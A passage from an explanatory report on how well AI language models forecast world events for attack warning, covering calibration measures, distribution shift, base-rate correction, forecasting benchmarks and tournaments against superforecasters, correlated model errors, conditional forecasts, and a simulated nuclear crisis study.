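Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and measure how often they agree. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but the answers could all agree and still be wrong if they depend on one false news report about A's troops. The measure is also crude for small samples, since the agreement among five answers can be 80% or 100% but nothing in between.

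### Measuring overconfidence and correcting it

Machine learning researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester takes the model's chosen answer in each case and its confidence in that answer, then sorts the cases into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%. For each bin, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it:

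ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the total number of cases and nₘ the number in bin m. In the earlier example of ten crises, the model gave five of them a 10% chance of attack, which counts as 90% confidence in "no attack", and it was right in four. It gave the other five an 80% chance and was right in three. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. (The calibration error in the Brier score squares the gaps, so the two measures aren't comparable.)

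Averaging can hide the errors that matter most in a warning system. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in 990 routine cases but gives a 90% chance of attack in ten dangerous ones, only three of which end in attack. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.006. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between predicted and observed rates in any bin. Here it would be 0.6, though an estimate from ten cases is very uncertain.

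Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, the temperature T. Developers leave the trained model unchanged and run it on a validation set, a group of cases with known outcomes that they kept out of training. They divide all the logits by T, convert the results into probabilities, and choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score. They then apply that T to every later case.

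For a yes-or-no event, dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Mandel and Barnes used the same formula, with a = 1/T, to correct the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Those forecasts were underconfident and needed a = 2.2, which is a temperature of about 0.45. Overconfident models need a temperature above 1. At T = 2, for example, 90% becomes 75% and 99% becomes 91%. As with the analysts' forecasts, the correction does not change discrimination.

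Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer neural network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an older, less accurate five-layer design. Temperature scaling, fitted on 5,000 validation images, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. They also observed that accuracy and calibration can diverge during training. Over one stretch, a network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic score got worse. But they assumed that the training, validation and test cases all came from the same distribution, and cases from a new crisis may come from a different one.

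### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shifts differ in what they leave unchanged, and that determines whether a correction can work.

| What shifts | What stays the same | Crisis example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The chance of attack, given the same evidence | A's past deployments involved up to 20,000 troops, and now it masses 150,000 |
| Base rates | How the evidence looks before attacks, and how it looks otherwise | A new government in A attacks more often but prepares in the same way |
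| The relation between evidence and outcome | Neither of these | A used to send field hospitals to the border only before attacks, and now sends them on every exercise |

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates a shift in base rates with pneumonia. During an outbreak, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before, even though the disease causes the same symptoms. According to the paper, this pattern suits problems in which the outcome causes the evidence, while a shift in inputs alone suits problems in which the evidence causes the outcome. Warning of an attack involves both kinds of evidence, because a decision to attack causes field hospitals to move, but an ally's withdrawal may cause the decision. A model that uses both is therefore unlikely to face a pure case of either shift.

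### Correcting for the wrong base rate

Attacks often make up a much larger share of training data than of real-world cases. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, assembled 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of these, or 0.34%, were records of pairs at war. They showed that researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, saving up to 99% of the cost of collecting data, as long as they correct the results. Keeping nine peaceful cases for every war would make wars 10% of the data set.

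Suppose B's model learned from data in which 10% of cases were attacks, and it now gives a 60% chance of attack. If the true base rate is 0.1%, the correction is:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5, and the training base rate of 10% means odds of 1/9, so the evidence raised the odds by a factor of 13.5. Multiplying the true base-rate odds of 1/999 by the same factor gives odds of about 0.0135, or a probability of 1.3%. Temperature scaling couldn't make this correction, because it never moves a forecast from one side of 50% to the other.

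| Model's output | Corrected for a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The lower rows show how much the result depends on the model's calibration. If attacks followed only 90% of the model's 99% forecasts in tests, the corrected figure should be 7.5% instead of 47%. Developers should therefore fix any overconfidence before they correct for the base rate. King and Zeng found the opposite error in logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, which can substantially underestimate the probability of rare events even with thousands of cases.

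The correction assumes that evidence like this precedes the same share of attacks, and appears in the same share of other cases, as in the training data. Suppose the preparations behind the 60% forecast came before 67.5% of past attacks and also appeared in 5% of other cases, which gives the factor of 13.5. If A starts staging the same preparations as exercises, so that they appear in 45% of other cases, the true risk is 0.15%. If A instead gives up most of its exercises and the preparations appear in 0.5% of other cases, the risk is 12%. The formula gives 1.3% in both situations.

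B may not know the current base rate either. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from a model's recent outputs, without waiting for outcomes. B's detector from the earlier example sounds an alarm in 90% of months with an attack and 5% of quiet months. If alarms sound in a share s of recent months, the estimated base rate is (s − 0.05) / 0.85. An older procedure, described in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), starts with a guessed base rate, uses it to correct all the recent forecasts, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that this procedure reaches the true base rate only if the model is fully calibrated.

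A change in A's behaviour can cause large errors in both methods. If A holds more exercises and false alarms rise from 5% to 10% of quiet months, the formula gives a base rate of about 6%, even if A is no more likely to attack than before. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without some assumption about what stays the same.

### Image and advertising models under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how changes in a model's inputs affect its calibration. They trained networks to classify clear photographs, then tested them on versions with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also trained a model on 37 million records to predict clicks on online advertisements, and tested it after replacing a growing share of its inputs with random values.

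The researchers compared ordinary networks with several alternatives, including temperature scaling and ensembles. Each ensemble combined the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting settings. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of each data set and the level that the worst quarter exceeded.

| Method | Photos, median | Photos, worst quarter above | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, worst quarter above |
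|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On the photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but much less as the distortion grew. Guo and colleagues had reduced the ECE to 0.008 with a larger network and undistorted photographs of the same kind. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Their ECE on the advertising data was slightly worse than an ordinary network's, but their Brier score was better.

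Ovadia and colleagues also gave pictures that weren't digits to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Most methods still produced confident answers. A classifier has to divide 100% among the categories it learned, and nothing in the formula makes it spread the probability evenly when the input is strange. A model of attacks might be equally confident about a kind of crisis missing from its training data.

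### Language models after post-training

After a language model is trained to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to compare six models before and after post-training. It raised average accuracy from 68% to 72% but increased the ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format, which marks who wrote each message, raised the ECE further to 0.22.

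The researchers then asked the models how likely possible answers to each question were to be right, presenting the same answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers used token probabilities, 18 when the models stated percentages and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

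Each question had four options and one right answer, so the confidence in all four should have added up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's. In Friedman's experiment with officials, the comparable total for two opposite statements was 110%. Presenting an answer as the user's is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though it doesn't remove it. An analyst could paste an estimate of A's intentions into a new conversation as their own, but the researchers tested only questions with known answers.

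Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs, can cause overconfidence through a detail of its arithmetic. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method in which a model produces several answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the spread of the group's scores.

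Suppose the true chance of an attack is 70%, and the model produces two estimates, 70% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the 90% estimate scores 0.25 higher if the attack comes, and the 70% estimate scores 1.10 higher if it doesn't. Over many such cases, the 70% estimate scores about 0.15 higher on average. But dividing the difference between the two scores by their spread makes every difference count the same, however large it was. The 90% estimate scores higher seven times out of ten, so training then favours it.

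Bereket and Leskovec trained a small language model to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on cells. With standard GRPO, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. It was 0.04 or less when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards or used either of two other training methods. Accuracy was almost the same throughout, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The outcome of a crisis also depends partly on chance, so a developer who trains a forecasting model with standard GRPO risks the same miscalibration.

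Overconfidence can also grow when each question has a definite answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO training on mathematics raised one model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

But reasoning does not always harm calibration. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence in each answer. GPT-5 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Across all the models, scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average,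 and five of the models did worse. Accuracy ranged from 55%, for the model that was also the worst calibrated, to 83%. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105.

The effect of reasoning also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once a model had committed to a line of reasoning. When post-training used a stronger model as a teacher instead, confidence was useful early on, but later, higher confidence could accompany worse answers.

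Developers can train for calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) asks a model for its confidence before and after reasoning. It trains the first figure to match how often the model solves the question, and the second to match whether this particular answer is right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, address a limit of reinforcement learning, which can reward only what a model already produces. A model that almost always states 95% rarely tries 60%, so it gets little reward for doing so. They first train the model on examples spread across the whole range of confidence, which reduced calibration errors across 16 sets of mathematical and general reasoning questions. These results are encouraging, but such questions have known answers, and calibration on world events needs to be tested separately.

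### Whether models notice an unfamiliar case

Language models sometimes become less confident in unfamiliar conditions, which at least warns their users. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions whose answers nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually stated about 25%, the chance of guessing right, and if anything were underconfident. But those questions were obviously unanswerable. A new kind of crisis may look much like an old one, so a model may not lower its confidence.

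Results are worse on harder questions that look answerable, which are a more relevant test. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) examined several sources of confidence, including token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among five answers. On much harder biomedical questions, the area under the ROC curve for telling right answers from wrong ones fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Temperature scaling can't help because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

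Milder shifts harm calibration less. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted corrections on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others. A method based on agreement between answers had an expected calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested corrections under each of the three kinds of shift. They used records of language models judging whether answers were correct, and simulated each shift separately so that they knew what had changed. The table shows Brier scores for a correction fitted to the old cases, and for one that also adjusts for the new conditions without using new outcomes. When the base rate has shifted, the adjustment estimates the new rate. For the other two shifts, it gives more weight to old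 cases that resemble the new ones.

| What shifted | Fitted to old cases | Adjusted for the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| Base rates | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| The relation between evidence and outcome | 0.314 | 0.313 |

As the theory predicts, the adjustments helped with the first two shifts and had no effect on the last. When Afrin and Shihab moved the models between real tasks, such as from mathematics to summarising, neither adjustment helped. Estimating the new base rate made the forecasts worse than the models' raw figures in 49% of transfers.

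Recalibration was more useful when the researchers fitted it to a few outcomes from the new task. With 16 outcomes, temperature scaling made forecasts worse than the raw figures in 9% of transfers, compared with 13% when fitted to the old task. For Platt scaling, which adjusts both the spread and the average level of the probabilities, the share fell from 34% to 12%. Most of these models were small and each task had only 40 questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

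A government trying to predict an attack can't easily get even 16 informative outcomes. At a base rate of 0.1% a month, there is a 98% chance that 16 months will pass without an attack, and a correction fitted to those months would push every forecast towards zero. B could instead fit the correction to questions that resolve quickly, as Moscow could have done with RYAN, but it would have to assume that the correction also works for attacks.

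## How well language models forecast world events

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast world events about as accurately as the best humans on the two main public tests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On 1 December, Wilson reported that professional forecasters finished Metaculus' summer tournament only 0.26 points per question ahead of the best bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

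### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a benchmark, or standard test, for comparing AI systems' forecasts. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of political violence. The rest are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

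The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems have mostly answered other questions since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructs the arithmetic for market questions. On the 57 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market prices had 0.100, a difference of −0.017. The market's average score across all the market questions is 0.077. Adding the two gives 0.060, an estimate of how the superforecasters would have scored on the whole set. The institute then converts this to a scale on which higher is better:

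Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The score is 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. In August 2026, the superforecasters had a score of 75.6 on market questions, and the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had 76.6. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

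AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because looking up figures and working out base rates helps with those questions. On the overall score, the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was far from significant (p = 0.41). The institute says the results fit parity better than superiority. Even parity came sooner than many people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), which introduced an update to the benchmark in October 2025, contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's prediction that AI would match top forecasters in 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction of one to two years.

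### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus recruits human forecasters for each of its contests with bots. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions in early 2026, and ten professionals with excellent records answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not influence the selection.

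The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If they gave an event a 66% chance, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots score −9.5. The right-hand column of the table converts each season's average score into a typical shortfall in probability.

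| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The apparent decline in early 2025 may be noise, because the margins of error were around ten points either way. The later improvement is too large to be noise. Individual professionals still have a slight edge. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

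Forecasts have improved partly because of better models and partly because of better software around them. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that used a single prompt finished second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of that kind finished 18th out of 173. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good supporting software is worth about nine months of progress in the models.

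AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cites that result and withdraws a claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. De Neufville now works with Preseen and so has an interest in how these systems are judged.

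These results supersede earlier research. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them news summaries to work from. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.135 compared with 0.188 for the older GPT-4o, but it was significantly less accurate than the experts. Lu extrapolated that models would match experts on such questions before May 2027.

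### Objections to the comparison with humans

Good Judgment is the leading critic of the claim that language models forecast as well as superforecasters. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It would lose customers if a cheap model were as good, but readers can check most of its objections.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares steadily improving models with human forecasts collected only once, in July 2024. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, while even a basic client order gets at least 16. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time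 and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus tournaments answer much of this objection. Their professional forecasters predict the same questions as the bots at nearly the same time and can see one another's forecasts, yet they finished only narrowly ahead. Good Judgment's July article cites Metaculus as finding that professionals led "by a large margin" in every competition, which was true up to mid-2025 but not in 2026.

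A model can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price, because the benchmark shows forecasters each price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. The institute that runs the benchmark reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus calculates that anyone who submitted those prices would earn a Brier Index of 70.9, and that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did do better, though the superforecasters also had the prices and some mentioned them in their explanations.

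Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a tougher standard, the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. These results don't prove that any forecasts were copied from the market price, since independent analysis may produce a similar forecast.

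An intelligence agency will often want a forecast for which no market exists. The institute ran its own baseline models, which have no special tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. Their typical Brier Index fell from 68.1 with the price to 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Where a market exists, a model that relies on its price will reproduce any error in it, including the tendency of prediction platforms to overestimate the chance of military events.

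Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Most questions that have already resolved are short-term, and Dominus found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The short horizon matters less for a 30-day warning of attack than for a five-year assessment. More importantly, a good record on football, temperatures and nearly settled questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast a foreign leader's choices.

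### Accuracy is not calibration

Both tests use scores that combine calibration with discrimination, so a bot that was more overconfident than the professionals could still tie with them if its discrimination was better. De Neufville writes that AI forecasters are sometimes too sure of their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability.

Developers correct for some of this. According to Metaculus, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. These corrections suit a tournament like spring 2026's, where a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes", but they could do harm when the bots forecast rare attacks. A bot with a minimum of 2% would report 2% for an attack with a true risk of 0.1%, an error large enough to change some decisions in the earlier cost-loss example.

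The most detailed calibration figures come from KalshiBench. For this test, Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. The models had no search tool. The best was Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.227. Answering 40% every time, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.240. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12, and it was overconfident at both ends of the scale:

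| Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts | Number | Average stated probability | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Above 90% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

About one in five of the events in the top row happened, although the model gave them almost no chance. The numbers are small, but this is worrying for anyone who would use such a model for warning.

Nel reports much worse calibration for the other four models. GPT-5.2, which reasoned at the greatest length, had an ECE of 0.395, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. A mix-up over the answer format probably explains much of that figure. The instructions asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, although most of the events did not happen. It probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" would have been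 scored as a confident "yes". When it stated more than 90%, the event happened only 34% of the time, but its yes-or-no answer was right 72% of the time. Being right 72% of the time at an average confidence of 96% is still clear overconfidence, though far less extreme than the reported ECE implies.

The Metaculus results also cast doubt on the conclusion about reasoning. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models with news search at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting.

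In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about 3,000 Polymarket questions, again without search. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The newer versions were no more accurate than the older ones. According to the dates in the paper, three of the four had training data from after the start of that period, so their small advantage may come partly from remembered answers.

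The systems that succeeded in the 2026 tournaments differ from the models in these two studies, so their success does not refute the studies. Nel, and Li and colleagues, tested models that could use only the question and their training. The tournament leaders search the news, combine forecasts and correct the result. An official who types a question about A's plans into a chatbot with search switched off is relying on the kind of model that barely beat the base rate. Even with search switched on, the official cannot tell from the tournament scores how often A would attack after the chatbot answered 5%.

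### Results on conflict and foreign policy alone

Researchers have published very little about how well models forecast conflict and foreign policy alone. Li and colleagues report separate scores for geopolitics, but these are based on at most 34 questions per model.

| Model | Brier score, all questions after mid-2025 | Brier score, geopolitics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.102 |
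| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.229 |

This ranking is hard to believe. Opus 4.6 comes last, with more than twice the error of the older Opus 4.1, while the smallest model, which did worse than the base rate overall, almost matches Sonnet 4.5. Five questions on which one Opus model assigned 95% and the other 5% could produce the whole gap between them. Most models had lower error on geopolitics than overall, but that could be because few of the geopolitical events happened, which makes a low error easy to get.

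Other studies offer even less evidence. KalshiBench had six questions about world affairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 got three of them right. Lu found that models did better on politics than on economics, but the political questions included domestic ones, such as when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, a subject governments are likely to worry about. Lu attributes this to censorship in the company's official service.

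ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED's conflict data, but its published rankings combine them with questions about share prices and economic statistics. The conflict questions are also about figures in a regularly updated series, which mostly reflect violence already under way. The Metaculus Cup has come closer to testing estimates of intention with the question "Will the US attack Iran?", but a handful of such questions cannot establish calibration.

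Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' forecasting ability varies greatly with a question's subject and wording. When Lu asked models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discussed what had happened, set on the day the answer became known, o3's average error rose from 0.135 to 0.199.

### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

An official who distrusts one model's estimate may ask two others. If all three put the chance of attack near 70%, the agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. For n equally accurate models whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging their estimates is worth as much as having this many independent ones:

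effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further models can take the total past two.

Several things can lead different models to make the same errors. Their developers train them on much the same text from the internet and use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Bots with different names may also run on the same model. In Metaculus' survey of bot makers after the spring tournament, nine of the ten highest-placed respondents were using GPT-5.4. In a crisis, the models would probably read the same news reports, so a false story about A's troops could mislead all of them, much as one newspaper article could reach Moscow through several KGB stations.

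The size of the correlation is harder to establish. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But the paper defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation even if their forecasts are unrelated. If two programs independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro's 0.77 is therefore poor evidence of shared reasoning and unsuitable as ρ in the formula.

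All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, as the officials in Friedman's surveys tended to do. If newer models share this bias, they will all lean towards "yes" when asked whether an adversary will attack. Asking more models would not remove the bias, but Friedman's test with opposite statements would expose it.

Li and colleagues measured the correlation between models' squared errors, which would be zero for the two random programs. It rose from 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on those after mid-2025, mostly because the Claude models gave similarly cautious forecasts for events they could not have memorised. Even this measure is imperfect, since two models that always forecast 30% would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, the result suggests that models resemble each other most on unfamiliar events, when a second opinion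 would be most useful.

Combining models can still help a little. In the Metaculus spring tournament, the two best bots together did better than the best one alone, but teams of up to ten did no better than the pair, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals. Weak bots lowered the team's score, so the result does not isolate the effect of shared errors, but it does show that following a large majority of bots can produce poor forecasts.

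Human analysts who consult the same models are not independent of them either. Spiro looked for signs of this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from people learning about actual events. The study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the models may still have had a modest influence.

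### Conditional forecasts

B needs separate estimates of the chance of attack if it mobilises and if it doesn't. These are conditional forecasts, which models have been worse at. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to have fully learned the concept. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they thought models were still behind top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark.

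*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a more abstract experiment. Researchers gave models data on several variables and asked them to estimate probabilities. The models were less accurate when estimating the probability of one outcome given another, which requires ignoring the cases where the condition does not hold.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of its own action. Suppose B's mobilisation always halves the risk of attack, but B mobilises mostly in severe crises. The table shows 2,000 invented crises, half of them severe.

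| | B mobilises | B does not mobilise |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crises | 160 attacks in 800 (20%) | 80 attacks in 200 (40%) |
| Mild crises | 1 attack in 100 (1%) | 18 attacks in 900 (2%) |
| All crises | 161 attacks in 900 (18%) | 98 attacks in 1,100 (9%) |

Attacks are twice as common after mobilisation, although mobilising halves the danger in every crisis. A model that answered "18% if you mobilise, 9% if you don't" would be perfectly calibrated, but a minister who took those figures as advice would not mobilise and would double the risk. The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates how the risk in this particular crisis changes depending on whether B mobilises.

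One remedy is to make the conditions more specific. If the question specifies that the crisis is severe, the right answers become 20% and 40%, which reflect how useful mobilising actually is. Alexander notes that an AI system could easily forecast every combination of ten such yes-or-no conditions, 1,024 in all, which no human team would attempt. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if B's leaders mobilise because of something missing from the model's information, such as a report from a spy.

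Since nobody can replay a real crisis, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then check causal forecasts against those frequencies, at least for the game.

### How much the tests resemble an intention estimate

Forecasting on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus tournaments shares some features with estimating an adversary's intentions. The outcomes are unknown at the time of the forecast, each question defines what counts as "yes" and by what date, and the better systems use current news. Other features of intention estimates are rare or missing in these tests.

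| Feature of an intention estimate | In these tests |
|---|---|
| The event is very rare | Seldom: a third of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved "yes" |
| Evidence includes secret reporting | No |
| Somebody is hiding or faking the evidence | Perhaps in a few questions about conflict |
| The forecast may change the outcome | Hardly ever |
| The answer depends on what the user does | No |

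Because disasters are rare, a single one could overturn the rankings. If the professionals had given a 10% chance to a war that then happened, and the bots had given it 1%, the bots would have lost 230 points on that question. Averaged over the 99 questions they shared with the professionals in the spring, that is 2.3 points per question, almost nine times the summer gap. If the war had not happened, the bots' lower forecast would have gained them about a tenth of a point per question.

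Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which favours low estimates of this kind. This is sound advice for most tournament questions and, in most months, for A and B. But an attacker who wants surprise will try to make the status quo look secure, whereas the people behind most tournament questions have no reason to deceive a bot.

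## Language models predicting an opponent in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three language models in simulated crises, where the opponent gains when the forecaster is wrong. Each model led a nuclear power and forecast its rival's next move before choosing its own. Most forecasts were fairly close, but several were badly wrong on the turns that decided games. The models also stated how confident they were, but Payne did not compare their confidence with their accuracy, so the study did not measure calibration.

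### How the games worked

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states were invented but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. The crisis had one of seven causes, such as a test of alliance leadership or a race for mineral deposits. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

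On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill as a forecaster. It then forecast the opponent's next action, gave its reasons and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. The models could see what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and reminders of major nuclear surprises stayed in view for longer.

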